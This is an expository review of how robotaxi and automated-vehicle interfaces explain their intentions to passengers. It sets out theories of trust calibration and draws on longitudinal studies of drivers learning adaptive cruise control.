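# How automated vehicles tell passengers what they intend, and whether this builds well-founded trust on first rides

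## Automated vehicles, explanations and calibrated trust

An automated vehicle does all the driving itself, at least under some conditions. Most people will first encounter one as a robotaxi, a driverless taxi that carries paying passengers in a growing number of American cities. A robotaxi informs its passengers through its interface, which consists of screens, sounds, lights and vibrations. Engineers and psychologists have spent years working out what that interface should convey. Some want passengers to trust the vehicle, while others want passengers to trust it only as much as it deserves, which is harder to test.

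On someone's first robotaxi ride, late in the evening, the car might brake hard on a street that looks empty, wait a second or two and drive on. In an ordinary taxi, a glance or a muttered word from the driver would often be explanation enough, and the passenger could ask if it wasn't, but this car has no driver. Its sensors may have detected a person the passenger hadn't noticed, about to step out between two parked vans, or its software may have mistaken a plastic bag for something solid. The braking would feel the same to the passenger in either case.

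A published account from Texas comes close to this. In November 2026, Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* retold a newspaper column in which the British broadcaster described booking two Tesla robotaxis. The first stood still around the corner while its onboard assistant said it was already moving. The second, a Cybercab with no steering wheel or pedals, reportedly ran red lights and braked sharply for obstacles that Clarkson says were not there. At the destination it kept going, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over, and passed several spots that looked fine to Clarkson. This is one passenger's story, and the sensors may have detected something real that he did not see. But Clarkson had no way to find out, and he was worried for about ten minutes.

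Sudden braking can injure people as well as unnerve them. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers at two robotaxi companies.

### Who must watch the road

The usual scale for driving automation is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The scale matters here only for what it requires of the human, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public-education campaign, summarizes. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must take over on request.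 At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over. A Level 4 system works only under limited conditions, while a Level 5 system would work everywhere.

Most cars with automation on sale today offer driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver stays responsible. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems of this kind, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis.

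A Level 3 system depends on a person who is ready to step in. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, describes someone able to operate the vehicle and receptive both to take-over requests (signals for a human driver to resume control) and to evident system failures. FAME's *Passenger* (2025) defines a passenger as a user with no role in operating the vehicle, which can include the person behind the wheel. In its example, someone in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature is a driver on the slip road, a passenger once the feature is on, and a driver again before the exit. The level applies to the feature running at that moment and describes what the person should be doing, so, as SAE International points out, a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

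Lawmakers have adopted much the same division. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms, lists driver, fallback user and passenger as distinct human roles under the United Nations' June 2026 rules on automated driving.

### What trust can change

A supervising driver's trust affects when they intervene, and people have long made the mistake of trusting automation too much or too little. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later research relies on heavily, describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. It also describes a cruise ship whose crew, after the navigation system malfunctioned, let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Researchers call this kind of over-reliance misuse. They use the term disuse for the opposite error, as when paper-mill operators in the review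 rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Cars show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 2023 survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* covered experienced users of Level 2 cars. They switched the system off mainly because they did not trust it and because they enjoyed driving. Drivers who trusted it more also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. These habits are self-reported, so they cannot establish how much attention drivers withdrew from the road. Still, they suggest why a Level 2 carmaker should be wary of an interface that makes drivers feel safe.

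The choice is slightly different for a person on stand-by at Level 3, who must decide how absorbed to get in a book or film and how quickly to respond when the car signals them to take over. Too much trust may leave that person unprepared, while someone with too little may supervise the whole trip and gain nothing from the system.

The passenger in the opening example cannot steer or brake. *Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Anderson, Klauer and colleagues, 2026), written for the American road-safety regulator, lists what a passenger can do: close the door, choose a seat, fasten the belt, start the ride, and ask for it to end early. To this list we can add deciding whether to book at all and how to spend the journey, such as reading or anxiously watching the road.

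Seat belts are the clearest case where a passenger's judgement could affect an injury. In a 2017 IIHS survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 74 percent of adults said they always belted up as passengers in personal vehicles, against 57 percent in ride-hailing cars. Anderson and colleagues then took 42 people on short rides in a human-driven car and two driverless concept vehicles. On 94 percent of trips, participants fastened their belts before pressing the button to start. Two people had not done so in the human-driven car and five had not in the driverless car with the same seats, but the sample was too small for this difference to be meaningful. The study therefore found no sign that an absent driver makes people careless. However, the driverless system would not activate until everyone had buckled up, and the study, which focused on belts and seats, did not examine whether more trusting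 riders buckled less.

The stop button is harder to judge. In the same concept vehicles, pressing it brought the vehicle to a controlled stop. A passenger who trusts the car too little might stop it when it is driving well, possibly in an awkward place, and one who trusts it too much might not press the button when the car has gone wrong.

Sleep shows how much a robotaxi passenger's role differs from a Level 2 driver's. Carlson and Lung (2026) reported in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. In Los Angeles, firefighters woke one man nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, because a remote assistant had tried to rouse him through the speakers and then called 911. Such incidents are a nuisance and take up firefighters' time, but the passenger has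 no driving duty to neglect, whereas a Level 2 driver who falls asleep has abandoned the one safeguard the system relies on.

For this reason, findings about drivers do not automatically apply to passengers. A warning that gets a driver to brake half a second sooner is useful, but a passenger cannot act on it and may only be frightened. A long explanation that would distract a supervising driver might suit a passenger who has time to read it. Passengers may also have a different view, since one of the concept vehicles had facing rows of seats and 40 percent of participants rode in it with their backs to the direction of travel. Results from drivers can suggest what to try with passengers, but those ideas still need to be tested with passengers.

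Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) make a similar distinction in their review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. They write that where a car may hand control back, the driver needs information for the handover. At the highest level of automation, they write, the need for information may not be safety-critical, and its purpose shifts towards trust and comfort. This seems broadly right, though passengers may still need safety information about seat belts and stop buttons.

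### Four kinds of information

This literature uses "explanation" loosely. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines it as information that gives, in intelligible form, a reason or part of a reason for an event. Yet the paper also calls for vehicles to explain what they have "seen", done and might do, and much of that involves no reason. It helps to separate what the vehicle perceives, what it will do, why, and how certain the system is or where its limits lie. If the robotaxi on the empty street braked for a person between two parked vans, for example, it could tell passengers any of these.

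| Information | What the passenger might see or hear | What the passenger still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle perceives | A figure on the screen, between two vans | Whether the car is braking because of that figure |
| What it will do | "Car is braking", or a stopping point on the planned path | Whether there is any good cause to stop |
| Why | "Person near the road" | Whether a person is really there |
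| Certainty and limits | "Possible pedestrian, view blocked"; or a notice before the ride that the car sometimes brakes for harmless objects | Whether this particular stop was necessary |

Researchers call "Car is braking" a "what" message because it states the action, though some papers call it a "how" message. "Person near the road" is a "why" message. An intention display is any display of what the vehicle is about to do, such as its planned path or next manoeuvre. "Car is braking" adds little once the passenger can feel the car slowing, but the same message two seconds earlier would give the passenger time to brace.

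A picture of the surroundings also explains less than it seems to. On a busy street, the screen may show a dozen people, and the passenger has to guess which of them matters. Even a clear reason may not answer the passenger's question. The reason Clarkson's Cybercab gave for driving on was that it was looking for a safe place to stop, but Clarkson presumably wanted to know why the places it passed were unsuitable. Such "why not" questions may deserve more attention than they get. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Omeiza and others in which answering these questions improved people's understanding more than other types of explanation did.

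Information about certainty, unlike the rest, can lower trust when lower trust is warranted. A company that wants to reassure its customers therefore has a reason to leave it out.

### Trust and its fit

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and people can rely on a vehicle without trusting it. For example, they sometimes take a robotaxi because it is raining and no other car is free. The number of rides people take is therefore a poor measure of their trust.

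Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. For example, someone might rely on the weather forecast to plan tomorrow's washing, but not a wedding three weeks away. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, as when a motorist follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of those abilities, as when a shopper adds up every receipt by hand although the till has never been wrong. Lee and See add that trust should also vary with ability, a property they call resolution. If a car copes much worse with fog, a rider who feels equally at ease in thick fog and on a dry afternoon has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is right.

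For robotaxis, crash data give at least a partial measure of how much trust is warranted. IIHS researchers compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower overall, ranging from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A passenger who thinks a Waymo is more dangerous than an ordinary taxi probably trusts it too little. No comparable figure exists for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their mileage. An average over millions of miles also cannot show whether the car had good reason to brake at a particular moment.

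Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, and complain that some researchers still try to maximize trust regardless of the technology. Suppose two robotaxis brake and announce "Obstacle ahead", but the first has detected a pedestrian and the second has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. If the message reassures both passengers equally, it may bring the first passenger's trust closer to the right level, but it probably moves the second passenger's trust further from it. Researchers who tested only the first car would conclude that the message had worked.

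Whether passengers can tell such cases apart depends partly on their mental model, which is their working picture of what a system does, how it will behave and where it fails. For example, people who turn a thermostat to maximum to warm a room faster are usually acting on a wrong mental model. Transparency is the extent to which users can access a system's perception, plans, reasons and limits. A parcel-tracking page shows where a parcel is but often gives little explanation of why it is delayed.

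First exposure means a person's first ride or drive with a system, together with what they were told just before it. Walker and colleagues describe an initial mental model that comes from personality, the media and acquaintances, and on first use a person's trust depends on little else. Someone who has heard that the car brakes for people its passengers cannot see may take the stop on the empty street as proof that it works, while someone who has just read about Clarkson's ride may take it as proof that it doesn't.

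## Theories of how a new user comes to trust a vehicle

Most theories of trust in automation began with people who supervised machines at work, such as plant operators and pilots. Chiou and Lee (2023) still had complex workplaces in mind when they reviewed the research in *Trusting Automation*. A first-time robotaxi passenger doesn't supervise the vehicle and has never watched it work, so the theories need some adjustment before they apply to first rides.

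### From belief to reliance

In Lee and See's model, which draws on social psychology, trust is an attitude shaped by people's beliefs about a system, for example that it brakes for pedestrians. Trust shapes their intention to rely on the system, and they then do so unless something prevents it. Other attitudes also affect the intention, especially confidence in one's own skill. In a 1997 study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A passenger who knows a short cut may likewise have less trust in a robotaxi's route.

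Trust can rest on beliefs about a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust between two people often starts with predictable behaviour and later becomes faith in the other person's motives, but with automation the order can reverse. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted that purpose strongly from the start. Lee and See attribute this to people using whatever information they have, which for a newcomer is usually a statement of purpose rather than a track record. A first-time robotaxi passenger likewise has the company's app and advertising to go on, but no past rides.

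People also turn information into trust in different ways. They may reason from a crash statistic, put the robotaxi in the same category as an airport train, or relax because the cabin is quiet. Lee and See call these processes analytic, analogical and affective, and think that feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. Research on human teams suggests that the quick judgements come first. Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009) found that people's initial trust in new teammates depended mostly on how they categorised those teammates and on their own disposition to trust. It is less certain that this applies to vehicles, because a machine has no motives of its own and passengers can only guess at the motives of its designers.

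### Layers of trust and the feedback loop

In 2015, Hoff and Bashir instead divided trust by its source, into three layers that Walker and colleagues describe as they apply to driving. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is trust in one situation at one time, such as an overtaking manoeuvre in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. It has an initial part, which exists before the first ride, and a dynamic part, which changes during use.

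Walker and colleagues find the boundary between situational and learned trust too vague, because people learn about a system through the situations they meet. They prefer to separate expectations formed before use from calibration during use. This division seems more useful for a first ride, because a passenger who has been through only four or five situations has hardly any learned trust apart from them.

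The psychologist Johannes Kraus and co-workers joined Lee and See's account to Hoff and Bashir's in a feedback loop. Applied to the hard stop on the empty street, it has six steps:

1. A friend has told the passenger that robotaxis drive cautiously.
2. The passenger therefore expects a smooth ride.
3. The car brakes hard for no visible reason. If a message appears on the screen, the passenger observes that too.
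4. The passenger compares the stop with the smooth ride they expected, and the two do not match.
5. The passenger revises a belief, perhaps deciding that the car is less predictable than it seemed, or that it is even more cautious than the friend said.
6. Trust falls or rises accordingly, and the passenger takes the new level into the next junction.

At the fifth step, what the passenger already believes tips the interpretation one way or the other.

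Failures also affect trust much more than successes do, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). The paper describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked reliably, but fell quickly after the faults that the researchers introduced on trials 26 and 40. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. By that logic, a robotaxi that always stops 20 metres past the door might lose less trust than one that occasionally brakes for no reason.

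People learn about a system mostly by using it, so how much they rely on it affects their later trust. Lee and See point out that someone who distrusts a system won't use it and so gets little evidence that could change their mind. This is also a problem for robotaxi research, because a survey of riders leaves out everyone who was too wary to book. High trust can also sustain itself, because people monitor a system less when they trust it. Walker and colleagues warn that reading or watching films at the wheel keeps people from observing what the vehicle does. A passenger looking at a phone may likewise miss most of the evidence about how the vehicle drives.

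Even an attentive passenger may learn little from a long journey if it presents few new situations. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations a person has met, rather than by hours or kilometres. Twenty trips down the same avenue in dry weather teach a passenger little about how the car behaves on other roads or in other weather. They add that people who have read about a system's limits tend to drop them from their mental model if they never encounter them. A passenger told before the ride that the car struggles in snow may therefore no longer expect this by the time it snows.

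### Why intention information should matter most early on

A new passenger's beliefs about a vehicle rest on so little evidence that a single event can change them greatly. Suppose trust is the average of all a person's experiences on a 7-point scale, and what a new passenger has heard beforehand counts as two experiences scoring 5. A frightening stop that scores 2 lowers the average to 4. For a regular passenger with 20 experiences averaging 5, the same stop lowers it only to about 4.9. Real trust isn't a plain average, since failures count for more, but a new passenger still has much less to offset a bad experience.

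First impressions can have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See cite 1998 research in which a system that began with low reliability earned less trust and reliance even after it improved. They also cite evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't.

An intention display acts on the second step of the loop. If the screen shows two seconds ahead that the car is about to stop, the passenger expects the stop, whereas the same braking without the display violates an expectation. The display also lets the passenger learn from uneventful driving, because each time the car does what it announced, the passenger sees that its announcements are reliable. After a few dozen rides, the passenger can probably predict most of what the car will do without the display, so it adds less.

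This is a good argument for expecting an early effect, but it has two gaps. First, a passenger who hears correct announcements learns that the car is predictable, but not that it is competent. A car that announced it would run a red light and then did so would be predictable but unsafe. Second, if a passenger's beliefs are easy to change early on, a misleading display can easily make them wrong. It would do the most harm on the first ride, when the passenger has nothing to check it against.

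### Reducing uncertainty

Uncertainty reduction theory, which comes from research on how strangers get to know each other, is one account of why information should build trust. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) applies it to automated vehicles. According to the theory, people dislike being unable to predict what another will do, so they look for information, and their trust rises as their uncertainty falls. An explanation from the vehicle should therefore raise trust and lower anxiety by making its actions easier to predict.

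Du and colleagues predict from this that an explanation will raise trust whether it comes before or after the action, but that an earlier one will raise it more because it gives the person time to prepare and removes the shock. They also predict that trust will be highest when the vehicle asks permission before acting. They tested these predictions in a driving simulator with 32 people.

The theory fits the opening minutes of a robotaxi ride well, because the passenger does not yet know how the vehicle will behave. Its weak point is the step from less uncertainty to more trust. A passenger whose driver has taken three wrong turns and hit a kerb knows much better what to expect from that driver, but trusts them less. Du and colleagues' predictions do not cover this case.

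### Supporting awareness

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) wanted soldiers to know when to override a robot. Their US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, starts from situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In the standard account, a person first perceives the elements of a scene, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these steps into three levels of information that a machine could supply about itself.

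Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its prediction of what will happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. On the empty street, a robotaxi might show "Stopping" at level 1, "Person between parked vans" at level 2 and "Moving off in about five seconds" at level 3. An intention display mostly gives level 1 information, although a planned path with an arrival time also gives some level 3 information.

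In the standard account of situation awareness, each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues' levels do not have to build on each other, so a designer can leave one out. Someone short of time, for example, might need only the proposed action and its likely result. Designers therefore cannot assume that every announcement to passengers needs a reason, such as "Person between parked vans", and have to justify the reason separately. Extra information also gives people more to read.

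Chen and colleagues say explicitly that more transparency need not mean more trust. If the interface makes clear that a machine is unreliable, people should trust the machine less. Lee and See gave designers much the same advice ten years earlier: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants used four versions of its display, starting with level 1 information alone and adding reasoning (level 2), then predictions (level 3), then uncertainty. They trusted the robot most when the display showed all three levels without uncertainty. Adding uncertainty lowered trust slightly, but not significantly, and did not improve their understanding of the robot. Participants understood the robot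 better with predictions than without them, and reported no extra workload. The trust ratings do not measure whether that trust was well-founded.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe trust by its calibration, which is how closely it matches a system's ability, its resolution, which is how closely it varies with that ability, and its functional and temporal specificity. With high functional specificity, people trust or distrust particular functions. For example, Clarkson might reasonably have doubted his Cybercab's ability to find a stopping place without doubting its steering. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's ability from moment to moment, so that it drops when sleet covers the sensors and returns when they clear.

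People can calibrate their trust to some extent. In the pasteurization experiments of the 1990s, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Information about a system's reliability can also help. In a 2000 study described by Lee and See, knowing that a display of predicted aircraft movements was only partly reliable helped pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

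Passengers have a harder task than the plant operators, who could see which pump had failed, because a passenger feels only the motion of the whole car. Without an explanation, the passenger can't tell whether a jolt came from poor detection, poor planning or another driver's mistake, and can only blame the car as a whole.

### Two vehicles and one display

A made-up example shows how trust can rise without matching a vehicle's reliability any better. Vehicle A handles 99 of 100 difficult situations correctly, and vehicle B handles 90. Nobody tells the riders this, and each rider tries only one vehicle. Without a display, riders in both vehicles rate their trust at 5 out of 7. Adding a display raises both ratings to 6. The last row of the table shows a different display, which lets riders notice when the vehicle is having difficulty.

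| Display | Trust in A | Trust in B | Average trust | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reassuring | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Revealing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Vehicle B fails ten times as often as vehicle A, but riders shown the reassuring display still trust the two equally. Only the revealing display leads riders to trust A more than B. A researcher who looked only at average trust would miss this, because the average rises with the reassuring display and stays the same with the revealing one.

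These numbers can't show whether 6 is the right trust score for vehicle B, because there is no set way to convert situations handled into points on a trust scale. If handling 90 out of 100 difficult situations deserves a 6, the reassuring display brought trust in B to exactly the right level, but if it deserves a 3, the display moved trust further from the right level. Comparing the two vehicles is safer, since A deserves more trust than B under any sensible conversion.

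On a first ride, many riders could not tell vehicle A, which handles 99 percent of difficult situations, from vehicle B, which handles 90 percent. If a ride includes five such situations and failures are independent, the chance of a ride without a failure is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, in vehicle A and 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, in vehicle B. Most first-time riders in vehicle B would therefore not see it fail, and about 35 percent still would not have seen a failure after two rides. Experience corrects trust only when there is something to observe, which is perhaps the best argument for telling passengers about a vehicle's limits.

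To show that a display improves calibration, an experiment must vary the vehicle's ability as well as the display. That takes at least four groups, because the better and the worse vehicle must each be tested with and without the display. The key result is how much the display changes the gap in trust between the two vehicles. This change is (6 − 6) − (5 − 5) = 0 for the reassuring display and (6 − 4) − (5 − 5) = 2 for the revealing one.

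Chen and colleagues offer another method, which scores decisions. Accepting a correct action is a hit, accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, overriding a correct one is a miss, and overriding a wrong one is a correct rejection. A rider who never pressed the stop button in all 100 situations would score 99 hits and 1 false alarm in vehicle A, but 90 hits and 10 false alarms in vehicle B. A good display would turn some of those false alarms into correct rejections without adding many misses. Since passengers make few real decisions, researchers would probably have to ask them after each event whether the vehicle had acted correctly.

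### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly on an honest display in a poor vehicle. Uncertainty reduction theory, as Du and colleagues apply it, predicts that vehicle B's display should raise trust, because riders know better what the vehicle will do. Chen and colleagues' account predicts that it should lower trust, because riders can see how often the vehicle gets things wrong. Lee and See's theory also predicts lower trust. All the theories predict that trust will rise in vehicle A, so experiments with competent vehicles can't show which is right.

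The 2018 follow-up to the army report cites earlier studies to note that people sometimes trust a less reliable machine more when it shows its uncertainty, because they come to believe that it can detect its limits. Functional specificity may resolve this apparent contradiction. A rider could sensibly trust vehicle B to detect its own uncertainty and still doubt that it can get through roadworks. A single question about "trust in the vehicle" would not separate these two judgments.

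The theories make different predictions about what happens when passengers are told a vehicle's limits before the ride. Under uncertainty reduction theory, the notice should raise trust from the start because it gives passengers information. In the feedback loop, it lowers their expectations, so trust might start lower but should fall less when something goes wrong. Kraus and co-workers tested this in a driving simulator. Which prediction holds probably depends on when researchers measure trust.

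A smaller disagreement is over when the vehicle should explain an action. Uncertainty reduction theory favours explaining beforehand. Lee and See's account gives less reason to prefer this, since an explanation afterwards can still teach the passenger how the vehicle works, which helps at the next junction.

If a calm voice says "Everything is under control" every time either vehicle brakes, the passenger learns nothing about the street or the car. Read strictly, uncertainty reduction theory and the army model give no reason for trust to change in this case. Lee and See's theory does, because it treats trust as partly a feeling and partly a judgement about categories. A polite, well-timed voice may increase trust by reminding passengers of a competent chauffeur.

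Their review contains a good deal of evidence that this happens. In a 2001 survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like fast responses, a street address and photographs of the organization. More realistic images made people trust and rely more on a system that pointed out targets. In a 1995 study of alarms, people responded to warnings more slowly after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. None of these studies involved vehicles, though a robotaxi's detailed animation of the street could plausibly have a similar effect.

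Appearance can also indicate reliability, which the photographs did not. In a 1996 experiment that Lee and See describe, the brightness of each source on a display varied with its reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

A finding that passengers trust a vehicle more when it speaks than when it is silent therefore fits nearly every theory here, including the theory that the words don't matter. To test whether the words matter, researchers need a third condition, a message with the same voice, length and timing but no information. If this message raises trust as much as the real explanation does, passengers are responding to the voice.

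## Studies that follow trust from before the first drive

People judge a vehicle's early behaviour against what they already expect of it, so researchers studying a first ride need to know those expectations. A trust rating collected after the ride mixes them with the effects of the ride itself. Several research groups have therefore measured trust or understanding before first use and continued measuring for periods ranging from an hour to half a year.

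All participants in these studies sat at the wheel, and most used adaptive cruise control (ACC), a common driver assistance system. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it, slowing when necessary to keep a set gap behind the vehicle in front. The driver still steers and supervises, and has to brake when the sensors miss something, such as a stationary car. ACC does much less than a robotaxi, but it fails in known ways, so researchers can check people's beliefs about it against the facts.

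### Three descriptions of one system

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology published an experiment in which three groups read different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system. They picked 51 people from 396 applicants and sorted them into matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description that covered all the problems that would occur. Another read an idealised description that left the problems out, and the third read about extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports the results.

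| Description | Mental model after using the system | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The profile that the other groups moved towards | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Extra, false problems | Moved towards the correct group's, as the false problems faded | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Every group had the same car, so the right level of trust was the same for all of them. By the end, the groups also had much more similar ideas of what the car could do. Yet trust had fallen among people who had read the idealised description and risen among the rest, so the groups can't all have been moving towards the right level. People who had read the correct description met the same problems as those who had read the idealised one, but they knew about them in advance.

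Beggiato attributes the difference to mental effort, with trust falling more the more people had to revise their understanding of the system. They may also have felt misled. Someone who discovers that a description left out the system's problems has reason to doubt its writer as well as the car. The trust ratings can't separate these explanations. Neither requires the person to be driving, so a robotaxi passenger whose app promised a flawless ride could lose trust in the same way.

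The thesis concludes that designers should not hide problems and that more information is better in the long run. Even false warnings lowered trust only at first. This is encouraging, but the participants had agreed to come back for all three drives. A paying customer who starts with little trust may never book a second ride, and so never get to the stage where trust rises.

Beggiato and Krems also measured attention, which gives a better idea of whether trust was well-founded. Participants worked on a visual task during each drive, and the researchers counted how often they completed it. Drivers who see a risky situation coming should do less of the task. The correctly informed drivers did so on their first drive, before anything had gone wrong. Those given the idealised description did so only after meeting a problem once, so on the first drive they were busy with the task when the system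 reached its limits. They overtrusted the system because of what the description left out. Drivers who had read about false problems became less watchful from the second drive onwards, after those problems had not appeared.

However, all three drives used the same stretch of road, so some of this caution may have come from remembering the place rather than understanding the system. The attention results also apply only to drivers, since a passenger has no duty to look up from a game before a difficult junction.

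### Ten drives on a real road

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same real-road route ten times in two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth, when they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. It never fell substantially, although, as Walker and colleagues note, the drivers used the system on different bends, at different speeds and in different weather.

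Trust, acceptance and learning all followed the power law of learning, in which each new session adds less than the one before. The score after *n* drives is *a* × *n*ᵇ, where *a* is the score after the first drive and *b* is a small positive number. With made-up values of *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, the second drive adds about 0.36 of a point and the tenth about 0.07. The curve never becomes completely flat, so "levelled off" means that the later changes were too small to matter.

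If most of the learning happens in the first session, explanations should be most useful then, and the thesis recommends concentrating them there. But the smooth curve comes from people who had all read the manual. The road study had no uninformed group, and in the simulator, trust fell steadily among people given an idealised description. The curve therefore describes well-prepared beginners and may not fit someone who gets in without preparation.

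Limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered on the road tended to drop out of their mental models. In the simulator, the same kind of forgetting had been useful because the forgotten problems were false. On the road the limits were real, so part of the drivers' understanding got worse while their trust stayed high, a decline that measuring only trust would have missed.

To counter this forgetting, Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders, perhaps from a tutoring system in the car. In 2020, other researchers compared a digital in-car tutor with a brochure for drivers of partially automated cars. Drivers with the tutor used the automation more correctly and took over control better in the first session, and they relied on the automation inappropriately less often throughout. By the last session, though, they somewhat undertrusted it. Reminders may therefore need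 to become rarer, or appear only when a limit of the system is relevant, such as in the first heavy rain.

### New owners over six months

In both Chemnitz studies, the researchers chose the route. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks and who drove wherever they liked. The owners took the same test six times over six months. They judged 20 statements true or false, on points such as whether the system reacts to a traffic cone (it doesn't) and whether it may miss a stopped car (it may), and rated their confidence in each answer. They also predicted what the car would do in three traffic scenes.

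Scores improved over the six months, mainly because people learned more about the system's limits. Beggiato and colleagues found that such knowledge faded, but their drivers had just learned the limits from the manual, while many of the new owners presumably didn't know them at the start. People apparently learn limits by encountering them and forget those they have only read about. Carney and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of 132 drivers in everyday traffic, which found that situations that challenged people's understanding helped them correct it.

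The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the American non-profit that published the study, divides the owners into four types by knowledge and confidence. Only the owners with high knowledge improved, and some of those with low knowledge did worse in the last test than in the first. The foundation worries most about owners who knew little but were very confident, because half a year of ownership had not corrected them.

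The simulator experiment suggested that experience makes everyone's mental model more accurate, but every participant drove through the same planned problems three times. An owner who uses ACC on a quiet motorway might go months without meeting such a problem. Passengers are probably more like these owners, since nobody arranges for robotaxi customers to encounter the vehicle's limits on their first few rides.

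In an earlier experiment, reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), researchers used screening and training to form one group with a strong understanding of ACC and another with a weak one. The strong group scored 93 percent on the test and the weak group 66 percent. After six months, the new owners scored between these two groups, so experience had taught them less than good training would have.

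The study has some weaknesses as a check on the Chemnitz results. Taking the same test six times may itself teach people to think about motorcycles and traffic cones, and there was no comparison group of owners who took it only at the end. Only 30 of the 39 completed the final simulator drive, and their scores did not predict how they coped when the system reached its limits. The foundation attributes this to the small sample, which is plausible because drivers with poor mental models in the earlier experiment reacted later to such situations or not at all. The study also checks how mental models develop but not how trust does, since a driver can be entirely confident in the answer that the car will fail to detect a motorcycle.

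Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, studied the more basic question of whether drivers know which assistance systems their car has. They say that many drivers misjudge their car's automation.

### A system that always failed

Perhaps experience corrects trust better when failures are frequent and obvious. In *Designer Driving* (2007), Kazi, Stanton and colleagues tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove with adaptive cruise control for five minutes a day on ten days, after a short practice on the first day. The system worked every day for one group, on a random half of the days for another, and never for the third. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated as soon as it passed 50 mph. All the students had read the manual for a working system.

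Trust in the reliable system rose from "moderate" to "quite high", mostly after the fourth day. Students whose car accelerated by itself every day rated their trust as "moderate" throughout. The groups differed significantly only on the seventh day. Kazi and colleagues call the moderate trust in the faulty car inappropriate and argue that "quite low" or "not at all" would have been more fitting. They also asked the students to draw how the system worked. The students quickly settled on a picture, but it did not match the designers'.

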